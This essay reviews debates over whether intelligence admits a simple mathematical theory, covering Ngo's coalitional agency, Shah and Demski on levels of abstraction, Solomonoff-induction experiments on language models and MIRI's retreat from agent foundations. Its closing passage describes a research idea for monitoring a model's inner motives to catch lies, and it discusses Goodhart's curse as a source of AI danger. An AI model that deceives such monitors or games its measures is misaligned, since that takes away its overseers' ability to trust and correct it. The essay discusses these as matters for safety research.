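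Volker Strassen found the first improvement in 1969. The schoolbook method multiplies two 2 × 2 matrices with 8 multiplications and 4 additions. Strassen's uses 7 multiplications, but it needs 18 additions and subtractions, and few people would guess the formulas. A programmer can apply it to larger matrices by repeatedly cutting them into quarters, so the reduction compounds. For matrices with 1,024 rows, the number of multiplications falls from 8¹⁰, or about 1.07 billion, to 7¹⁰, or about 282 million.

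Kosoy replied that one of two things is probably true of matrix multiplication:

- There is a best possible exponent, which most experts believe is 2, and an algorithm that gets as close to it as anyone likes. Mathematicians can understand both the algorithm and the proof that nothing beats it.
- Algorithms grow more complex without limit as they approach the best exponent, and finding them takes an impractical amount of computation or is impossible in general. Mathematicians can understand the proof of that fact.

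Either way, she said, people would understand the problem in the same sense that she expected them to understand intelligence. There might be one fairly simple and effective algorithm for intelligence, or an endless series of stronger and more complicated ones that are very hard to find. She thought the second possibility would make a long wait for AGI much more likely, since evolution's own search took enormous resources. In both cases, a theory could define intelligence and predict how it depends on program length and available computing power.

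The commenter suggested that an algorithm might be easy to find but long and hard to prove anything about, like the ones machine learning produces, a possibility that Kosoy's two cases leave out. Kosoy said that deep learning is poorly understood because the field is young, and noted that people built engines before they had thermodynamics. The commenter thought the difficulty might be permanent.

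Language models fit the commenter's description well. Engineers can state the training procedure briefly, but it produces billions of numbers that nobody can yet read as an explanation of what the model does. This shows that people can obtain very capable systems without first finding a simple theory of intelligence. It doesn't refute Kosoy, who could treat the finished model as another complicated object, like Africa, and look for her theory in the procedure that produced it.

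### Circles, ellipses and supermarkets

A commenter called Viliam offered a parable in support of realism. In it, a group of astronomers centuries ago insists that planets must follow a simple mathematical rule, and therefore move in circles, the simplest shape. Another group says that nature is too complicated for such rules and that there will always be exceptions. The first group is wrong about circles, but its intellectual descendants eventually work out how planets move. Viliam thought the sceptics had "no energy to move forward".

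Ngo agreed about astronomy but considered it a special case, because planetary motion is relatively easy to formalise and astronomers could only observe the planets, not experiment on them. He asked Viliam to imagine the same argument among sociologists studying what makes people happy, or venture capitalists studying what makes start-ups succeed. In those fields the sceptics can make progress by trial and error, as inventors and biologists do, while the theorists may spend years on elegant equations that rest on unjustified simplifications. Ngo thought that drawing on physics to reason about intelligence was itself a very good example of rationality realism.

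Another commenter gave an example that supports Ngo's view. In a famous experiment, shoppers who saw fewer kinds of jam bought more jam, and the result became a general law about choice in popular psychology. Supermarkets have since run thousands of trials and found that the effect depends on the product, the shop and the time of year.

However, Ngo's first reason is weaker than it looks. One reply noted that planetary motion was not easy to formalise before anyone had done it. An astronomer who had only seen circular orbits fail to fit might reasonably have grouped planets with start-ups as hard to capture in a theory. Viliam's story and Ngo's examples both depend on knowing how each subject turned out, and nobody yet knew this about intelligence.

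### Ngo's change of mind

One person replied to Viliam that the search for simple laws had succeeded most with computation, and expected the same for intelligence. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) also compared the study of agents to computer science, where people worked out much of the theory of computation without experiments. An anonymous critic answered that computation might be a one-off, unusually easy to formalise, and quoted Ngo's reply to Viliam in support.

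Altair published the post on 17 August 2025, and in September or October Ngo commented that his position had changed "dramatically over the last few years". He now basically endorsed "something very close to" what he had called rationality realism, though he would have to reread his own post to work out how close. He also thought that people should treat sociology, ethics and related subjects much more like physics. In 2018, he had given sociology as one example of a subject where that approach might fail.

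When someone asked for a fuller explanation, Ngo linked to the closest piece he had, and to another on why the usual division of AI research into "alignment" and "capabilities" is better understood as one between science and engineering. Elsewhere, a reader recalled that Ngo had once included agent foundations in an AI safety course only as a compromise. Ngo said he had changed his mind about that too. He used to focus on how the research applied to agents with infinite computing power, which he still did not consider very relevant, but he had become more optimistic about it as a study of idealised interactions between many agents.

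### A theory for every scale

In March 2025, soon after leaving OpenAI, Ngo said he hoped to find a single mathematical framework for how agents understand and influence the world. He considered expected utility maximisation and active inference the two best candidates so far, but found faults in both.

Expected utility works well for one-off choices from a fixed set of options. Ngo first objected that it treats beliefs and goals as entirely separate, although agents build both from the same concepts. Someone who wants to protect fish and then learns that whales are mammals may have to revise a belief and a goal together. Ngo also pointed out that agents often learn useful habits by trial and error long before they know why the habits work. A theory in which agents choose each action by consulting their beliefs and goals describes this process badly.

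Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, describes the brain as a stack of layers that make predictions. The lowest layer predicts the signals from the senses, and each higher layer predicts the one beneath it. When a prediction fails, the brain can revise it or act to make it come true. For example, a person who firmly expects to be warm but is cold may put on a coat. Ngo describes goals as beliefs so rigid that it is easier to change the world than to revise them.

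He showed how expected utility fits inside this theory, if one sets aside the value of gathering information and treats the logarithm of an outcome's probability as its utility. If the agent gives being warm a probability of 1/2 and being cold 1/8, the base-2 logarithms of these probabilities are −1 and −3, so being warm has two more units of utility.

Ngo thought active inference lacked an account of conflict within an agent. Economists can describe how two people bargain or compete, but as far as he knew, nobody could yet describe how two goals do so inside one active inference agent. He saw the same patterns in the parts of a mind, people, companies and countries, so he expected the right theory to be scale-free, meaning it would apply in the same form to all of them. His proposal, coalitional agency, treats every agent as a coalition of smaller agents that cooperate and compete. Marvin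 Minsky had published the general idea in *Society of Mind* in 1986, and Ngo hoped to make it mathematical.

### Alice, Bob and the cakes

Ngo used a small example to show what goes wrong when two expected utility maximisers merge into one. Alice and Bob each value cakes linearly, so that a tenth cake is worth as much as a first. By a theorem of John Harsanyi's, under reasonable-seeming assumptions, the merged agent's utility must be a weighted average of theirs. With ten cakes to share, let a be the number that goes to Alice and w the weight on her utility. Then

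U = w × a + (1 − w) × (10 − a) = 10(1 − w) + (2w − 1) × a.

If w is more than 1/2, each cake for Alice raises U, so she gets all ten. If w is less than 1/2, Bob gets them all. If w is exactly 1/2, U is 5 however the cakes are divided. The merged agent is then indifferent to who gets them, and the smallest incentive could lead it to take all of Alice's cakes and give them to Bob.

Alice and Bob might prefer to toss a coin, but an expected utility maximiser never prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results. Whoever lost the toss would also have a strong reason to back out. Ngo preferred the rule that one person cuts the cake and the other chooses, because each does best by following it.

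A commenter replied that Ngo had not taken linear utility seriously enough. Under linear utility, Alice would give up a certain five cakes for an even chance of slightly more than ten. Suppose the pair have £120 to spend, and cakes will cost £10 each for one of them and £15 each for the other, with each equally likely to get the lower price. If they split the money, each will get either six cakes or four, an average of five. If they spend it all on whoever gets the lower price, each has an even chance of twelve cakes or none, an average of six. The merged agent that Ngo thought useless would do this, and both would be better off in expectation. If they valued each extra cake less than the last, a merged maximiser would share the cakes anyway.

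Ngo agreed with these points, but said the solution would fail once the bargaining became slightly less ideal. Each bargainer would gain by lying about costs, and whoever learned that no cakes were coming would want to leave. The cake example therefore doesn't show a contradiction in expected utility theory. Its importance depends on how fully a theory of agents should account for lying and broken promises. Ngo took these as hints about what the theory gets wrong, but a defender could treat them as practical details.

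Ngo's own sketch gives each part of decision-making a mechanism meant to discourage subagents from gaming it. The subagents would form beliefs through a prediction market, much as in logical induction, bid in an auction for the right to carry out a plan, and vote on values. Ngo conjectured that expected utility maximisers who bargained over how to make joint decisions would often settle on something like this arrangement. He called the work vague and tentative, and asked for collaborators with strong mathematical skills.

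### An objection from a defender of AIXI

Cole Wyeth, who defends AIXI as a standard for agents, doubted that coalitions are essential. He argued that if every agent consists of smaller agents, the division never ends, and that some useful agents have no subagents, such as a basic chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by a fixed formula. His more serious example was a working approximation of AIXI that keeps its beliefs separate from its reward and can learn many different games from scratch.

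He also thought pressure to perform well would turn subagents into parts of a machine. A Portuguese man o' war is a colony of specialised organisms, but they work together so closely that a casual observer mistakes the colony for a single jellyfish.

Ngo replied that the division stops at subagents with very simple jobs, such as picking up a cup within the next second. He defended coalitions because real agents can't foresee everything. When one part of a mind produces a clever, convoluted plan, another part should be able to object that such plans usually fail, even if it can't criticise the plan on its own terms. He accepted that AIXI-like agents and coalitional agents "converge in the limit of optimality", but thought coalitions would be the better model even for agents well beyond human ability. Wyeth later became less confident that Bayesian theory was complete, though he still wasn't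 persuaded coalitions were the right replacement.

### Which claim Ngo now accepts

Ngo's 2025 comment refers to his original post, not to the two hypotheses into which he later divided it, so his current view of each has to be inferred. He very probably accepts the intelligibility of intelligence, because he seeks one mathematical framework for minds, companies and countries, and so must expect the best description of how they function to be fairly lawlike. In a post otherwise critical of the research organisation Resolution, he respected it for taking seriously the idea of "deep, principled theories of intelligence out there waiting to be discovered". According to Gillen, in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Demski and Garrabrant are among those looking for such a theory at Resolution.

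It is less clear whether he accepts realism in the redefined sense, that intelligence is well defined in the limit. His remark to Wyeth about convergence suggests that he does, since two kinds of agent can converge on a limit only if that limit is well defined. But he also told Wyeth that AIXI would become relevant only for agents that could plan in the real world as precisely as the best chess programs plan in chess, a level he placed well past superintelligence. He now seems to accept that laws of intelligence exist while still doubting, as he did in 2020, that the limiting case reveals much about the AGIs people worry about.

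## Whether such a theory would help make AI safe

A simple theory of intelligence could exist and still be no use to people trying to make AI safe. In his exchange with Demski during the Review, Shah listed three things that MIRI seemed unusually confident about:

- People can learn more than they already know about the rationality of ideal agents, or perhaps of agents in general.
- This knowledge will allow them to build AI systems that they understand better than present ones.
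- They will gain it in time to affect real systems, either because the research goes quickly or because AGI is far off.

Shah agreed that there was more to learn, but he was only partly convinced that learning it would lead to better-understood systems, and he didn't expect it to come in time. Demski also doubted that a theory would come in time, but he was so pessimistic about managing without one that he worked on the assumption that it would arrive. He thought people might build capable AI "blindly", with enough computing power and tricks, but would need a better understanding to align it with high confidence. He acknowledged that the same understanding could speed up work on more capable AI.

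### Levels of abstraction

Shah doubted that such a theory would be useful because people build complicated things in layers, each hiding the details of the one beneath. A programmer who writes x + y in Python can rely on getting the sum and forget about the processor. In the language C, the programmer has to remember that the sum may be too large for the memory set aside for it. A search engine rests on so many layers that it would be very hard to explain in terms of logic gates, the simple circuits near the bottom. Shah thought people could use so many layers only because the predictions at each one are extremely accurate.

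A less precise theory can still help with questions close to it. For example, someone who understands natural selection can work out that overusing antibiotics will favour resistant bacteria. But Shah claimed that such theories support only one level of abstraction above themselves. He expected MIRI's theories to stay imprecise and real AGI systems to be at least two levels above them, since researchers would have to use the theory to change machine learning and then use machine learning to build AGI. He held this view with "weak confidence". He and Demski agreed that the crux was whether a theory of rationality can be precise enough to build many levels of abstraction on, and Shah guessed that it can't.

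Precision matters so much because the unreliability of each level compounds. If we assume, as an idealisation, that levels fail independently, ten levels that each hold with probability 0.99 will all hold about 90 per cent of the time, but five levels that each hold with probability 0.7 will all hold only about 17 per cent of the time.

Filan doubted that imprecise theories are so limited. Theories of management are crude, but he recalled evidence that management advice considerably raises the productivity of companies in developing countries. He also credited liberal political theory with helping the founders of the United States design a successful government, though one that did not reliably follow its own principles. Shah considered both examples to be one level above the theory.

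Filan had a stronger reply, drawn from computing. He accepted that every extra level adds requirements that can fail, but argued that if a theory has known margins of error, engineers can design the next level to tolerate them. This is why a computer can keep working when some of its transistors fail. To extend the example, suppose engineers run three independent copies of each of the five levels and follow the majority. Each level then holds with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, and all five hold about 30 per cent of the time instead of 17 per cent.

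Copies help only if they fail independently, and three copies of a mistaken theory of rationality would all be mistaken in the same way. Shah also doubted that a theory of agents embedded in their world would have margins of error narrow enough to use. He cited deep learning, where, as far as he knew, theory gave tight error bounds only in special cases. Filan thought most of the levels between MIRI's theories and a working machine were unproblematic, but he too made an exception for machine learning.

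### Arguments that safety needs theory

Demski thought people could be confident in a system without making accurate predictions about it. In computer security, a good argument depends on a few assumptions that are each very likely to be true. It usually doesn't need an exact model of the attacker, and a system that relies on one is probably less secure. Three independent assumptions that each hold with probability 0.99 give about 97 per cent confidence, however complicated the rest of the system is.

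Shah replied that the assumptions must be about the system people actually build. If that system is a level or more above an imprecise theory, it is hard even to state the right assumptions, let alone be very confident in them. Demski's model therefore requires fewer assumptions, but someone still has to show that a trained neural network satisfies them.

Kosoy argued that a simple theory of intelligence exists and that safety requires it. Aircraft designers can usually ignore fundamental physics, but what they need to know depends on the danger. They need mechanics if the wings might break, chemistry if the fuel might explode, and meteorology and electromagnetism if lightning might strike. Kosoy thought the danger from AI comes from Goodhart's curse, in which strong optimisation of an imperfect measure defeats the measure's purpose.

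Suppose a report of n pages is worth 10n − n² to its readers, and a manager who can't judge its worth rewards length. An author who goes from two pages to five raises the report's worth from 16 to 25. Going on to ten pages for more reward lowers it to 0, and anything longer is worse than no report. Length was a good guide to worth until the author optimised it strongly. Kosoy pointed out that this problem doesn't depend on a particular computer or environment, and concluded that people need a general theory of rationality to deal with it.

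The conclusion is less well supported than the diagnosis. Gravity is also a completely general reason for aircraft to crash, but designers keep them in the air with detailed knowledge of wings and engines. A general danger to AI safety may likewise have remedies that depend on the particular system. Kosoy accepted that engineers would also need the messier levels, and claimed only that these would not be enough.

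She compared the role of an abstract theory of alignment to that of complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, in cryptography. Cryptographers use complexity theory to work out what guarantees a protocol can offer and under which assumptions. Engineers then have to find a practical implementation and make sure the assumptions hold. An alignment theory with this role would have a more modest aim than deriving a safe AGI from first principles, and it wouldn't require anyone to predict exactly what an AI will do. But unlike cryptographers, who can choose a protocol because it suits a proof, AI developers choose neural networks because they perform well.

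### What each view recommends

Filan said that if he became convinced that realism was false, he would care more about studying deep learning empirically and less about learning theory. He would be less interested in making probabilistic forecasts and less hopeful about an ideal theory of decisions and reasoning. He would also look for some higher-level subject that mathematics could describe better, and study that instead.

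LessWrong marks this comment as no longer endorsed by its author, but gives no reason. Filan may have withdrawn it because he had thought denying realism meant something much bleaker than Demski intended. The list still shows what someone might do if that bleaker view were true.

Shah made a similar recommendation, comparing AI safety researchers to biologists who want to know how antidepressants work. Reproductive fitness may be fascinating, but the biologists will learn more by giving an animal the drug and seeing what happens. Although conceptual work on the safety of machine learning is also imprecise, he was optimistic about it because it is directly about existing systems and needs only one level.

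Shah conceded that the case for theory is stronger if AI capabilities jump suddenly, because people would then have to get everything right beforehand and couldn't gather as much evidence from experiments. Even then, he wasn't convinced that MIRI's strategy was the right one.

### Whether theorists need experiments

Altair raised much the same concern in August 2025. He wrote that he could not experiment on powerful agents because none existed, and that creating one would be too dangerous. He thought existing models did not show the phenomenon he wanted to understand. He also thought that he and his colleagues already had enough information about agents from ordinary life and only needed to understand it. He therefore spent his time reading mathematics and trying to prove theorems, and found it hard even to think of a relevant experiment.

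In Altair's comment thread, an anonymous critic argued that people and current language models are both partly agent-like and can be tested now. A theory that applies to neither may not apply to the first powerful AIs either, particularly if those are as disorderly inside as Soares expected. The critic also warned of a selection effect. People remember the elegant mathematics that later proved useful, but for each theory that describes the world, countless equally elegant ones don't.

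A commenter called aysja answered that many basic scientific concepts, including parts of relativity, information theory and the Turing machine, came from thought experiments and mathematics. Researchers discard most experiments as well as most theories, and aysja thought the successes of theory were valuable enough to justify the failures. The critic replied that scientists had then tested those theories against observations and corrected them.

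Altair also cited Alan Turing, who he believed had worked out the theory of computation to build better computers. Two readers corrected him, and one recalled from a biography that Turing wanted to solve a problem in pure mathematics. The correction makes Turing a poor example of someone who set out to solve a practical problem by theory alone, though it doesn't affect Altair's claim that Turing needed no experiments. Another reader, Mateusz Bagiński, thought the study of agents might turn out to resemble the study of complex systems, in which researchers can prove some results but have to learn others by observation and simulation.

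Nate Showell compared agent foundations to string theory, which critics fault for studying energies that no experiment can reach. Altair answered that he wanted a theory that would make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. He said he constantly worried about whether his assumptions matched the world, and would look for practical tests once he had a theory that made strong claims. After more than three years he did not have such a theory, and he thought it might take a few more.

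Altair accepts that the theory must eventually pass tests, so he and his critics are closer than they first seem. They still disagree about how long a researcher can safely work without tests. Altair is probably right that an experiment can't check a theory nobody has stated. But experiments can also suggest what the theory should explain, and he gives the least support for his claim that ordinary life has already supplied enough information.

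### Language models and Solomonoff induction

Cole Wyeth gave some evidence in the thread that ideas from the field describe current AI. He had predicted that language models would behave rather like Solomonoff induction, the method of prediction that AIXI uses. The method gives each program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Suppose only two programs fit the data so far, a 10-bit program that predicts 0 as the next digit and a 13-bit program that predicts 1. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the method gives 0 a probability of 8/9.

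Nobody can carry out Solomonoff induction in full, but researchers can run random short programs and train neural networks on their output. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), a Google DeepMind paper, did this and found that larger networks performed better, but it could not guarantee that any network was as universal as Solomonoff induction.

In *LLM in-context learning as approximating Solomonoff*, a one-week project, Wyeth reversed the experiment. He tested models from the GPT-2 family, which had learned only to predict text, on 10,000 sequences of 0s and 1s from random programs. For comparison, he trained simple statistical models, which predict each digit from the few before it, on another 10,000 sequences. He also trained a neural network specifically for the task, but for only 52,000 steps, compared with Google DeepMind's 500,000.

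The specially trained network did best by a small margin, and the GPT-2 models easily beat the statistical ones. The larger GPT-2 models did not consistently beat the smaller ones, though one might expect them to if getting better at prediction in general meant getting closer to Solomonoff induction. Wyeth said it was still unclear whether the models were approximating Solomonoff induction or doing something else that happened to work. One commenter suggested that even a model that guessed patterns at random would do fairly well if it could express a wide enough range of them, because simple patterns can be expressed in more ways.

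Wyeth also mentioned a paper he had not yet examined, Bloem's *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025). Bloem passed random characters through small neural networks with random weights, which turned the noise into partly predictable strings. Bloem then trained a language model on about 20 million of these strings, each 512 characters long, and no real text, and tested it on Wikipedia, a German book and computer code. Guessing blindly among the 256 possible characters gives a loss of 8 bits per character, and the model's loss was much lower. The model also beat simple statistical models on the real data, and larger versions did better still.

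When Bloem trained the model further on Wikipedia or on the code of the Linux operating system, it reached about the same performance as a fresh model with roughly a million fewer examples. That figure leaves out the 20 million artificial strings used in the earlier training, so the total number of examples falls only if people reuse the model for many tasks. The model failed to beat the statistical models on most of the artificial tests. In one of these tests, six random digits are followed by the same six in reverse, so a perfect predictor needs only half a bit per digit. Bloem noted that a truly universal model should have no trouble with this task, and called the word "universal" a slight overstatement.

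There are theoretical arguments for and against the claim that large language models approximate Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) presents proofs that training approximates Solomonoff's weighting of hypotheses and that the finished model's predictions approximate his method. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) takes the opposite position. Sterkenburg, in *Solomonoff Induction*, questions whether the method is a suitable ideal for machine learning, and extends an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. In its basic form, the argument is that for any computable predictor, one can write a program that always outputs the digit the predictor considers less likely. The predictor then fails at every step on a sequence that a computer can easily produce, so no computable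 predictor can be universal.

Wyeth's and Bloem's experiments show that skill at predicting text overlaps with skill at predicting the output of random computations. This is a modest success for a theory that long predates language models. But the safety questions are mostly about what a system will try to do, and two models that predict text equally well could behave very differently as agents.

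### Guarantees for neural networks

Shah's remark that theory gives no tight bounds for deep learning is partly out of date. Researchers have since proved nontrivial bounds for some large language models, often for compressed versions of them. These bounds limit the average error on new text from the same source as the training data. *Proof idea* outlines a more ambitious result, which treats common types of neural network as equivalent to a computer with limited time and memory. It aims to show that the networks' total error will exceed that of an efficient predictor by only a limited number of bits. It is a sketch, and some steps rely on results that its author expects to be able to use.

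Even a tight bound on average error would not meet Shah's standard for safety. A model that behaves badly in one conversation out of 100,000 has a very low average error, but over a billion conversations it will behave badly about 10,000 times. The bound also stops holding if the model meets situations unlike those in its training data. Learning theory has moved somewhat in Filan's direction, but it does not yet provide the reliable level that he and Shah both found missing.

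### What became of MIRI's research

MIRI has largely given up on the theory arriving in time. By its own account, agent foundations became its main focus in 2013, and from 2017 to 2020 it prioritized new research that involved much more engineering. It began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020. MIRI (2024) wrote in December that alignment research, both its own and the wider field's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI had already named public communication and policy change as its top priority.

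In June 2024, MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team, after considering whether to redirect the team or keep it on as an independent group (MIRI, 2024). A staff member said the leadership did not have enough hope in the research to keep supporting it, though he thought it was good that the research existed. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. MIRI now works mainly on communications and governance (MIRI, 2025), including plans to halt the development of superintelligence. Its output in 2026 includes policy memos and news analysis.

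This decision supports Shah's doubt about timing more than his doubt about usefulness, because MIRI did not announce that a theory of agents was impossible or irrelevant. If governments halted AI development for a long time, theorists would have the time that Shah thought they lacked. One reader of the June newsletter asked why an organisation that wanted a pause would stop funding research that the pause would make possible.

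### Science and engineering

Ngo's views moved in the other direction. In *Defining alignment research*, he argued that people can't reliably sort research into work that makes AI safer and work that makes it more capable. For example, training a language model on human feedback makes it more obedient but also better at carrying out tasks. MIRI had kept some of its research secret because the research might help people build more capable AI.

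He proposed judging research instead by whether it deals with the worst thing a system might do or only with its average performance, and by whether it aims more at understanding how things work, as science does, or at making them work, as engineering does. Within science, he preferred research on what happens inside a system to research on its behaviour alone. By these standards, agent foundations is a central example of alignment research, and making models larger is a central example of capabilities research.

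Ngo's argument for science was that nobody understands neural networks well enough to say much about how they work. He expected major advances to be fairly simple and easy to recognise, like new theories in physics. This made him optimistic about handing some of the research to AI, since people could check the results. If he is right, theory might also arrive sooner than Shah expected.

This argument still leaves room for experiments. Ngo compared the study of neural networks to that of animals in the wild, where researchers such as Jane Goodall slowly collected observations that narrow laboratory experiments had missed. A later reviewer of the essay supported his focus on worst cases, arguing, much as Shah had conceded, that people can use fragile methods and repair them after each failure unless even one failure would be unacceptable, in which case they need robust methods.

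Ngo has also described how his own theory of agents as coalitions might lead to practical tools. He would first work out mathematically how subagents interact, then search inside neural networks for the patterns the theory predicts. Researchers could use those patterns to map a model's motives and watch for lies or unusual behaviour. He imagined that the most general subagents might explain 80 per cent of the variation in a model's choices, and the next level down 80 per cent of what was left. Two levels would then explain 96 per cent and three 99.2 per cent. Each added level would correct the one above it, rather than being another chance to fail, as in Shah's picture.

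Ngo accepted that such monitoring would not be fully reliable, because small subagents could combine in surprising ways. One commenter expected current networks to be too messy to contain a neat structure of subagents. Another replied that if AI systems develop this structure as they become more powerful, the beginnings of it should already be visible in language models. Researchers could look for it now, but Ngo was still working on the mathematics needed to specify what to look for.
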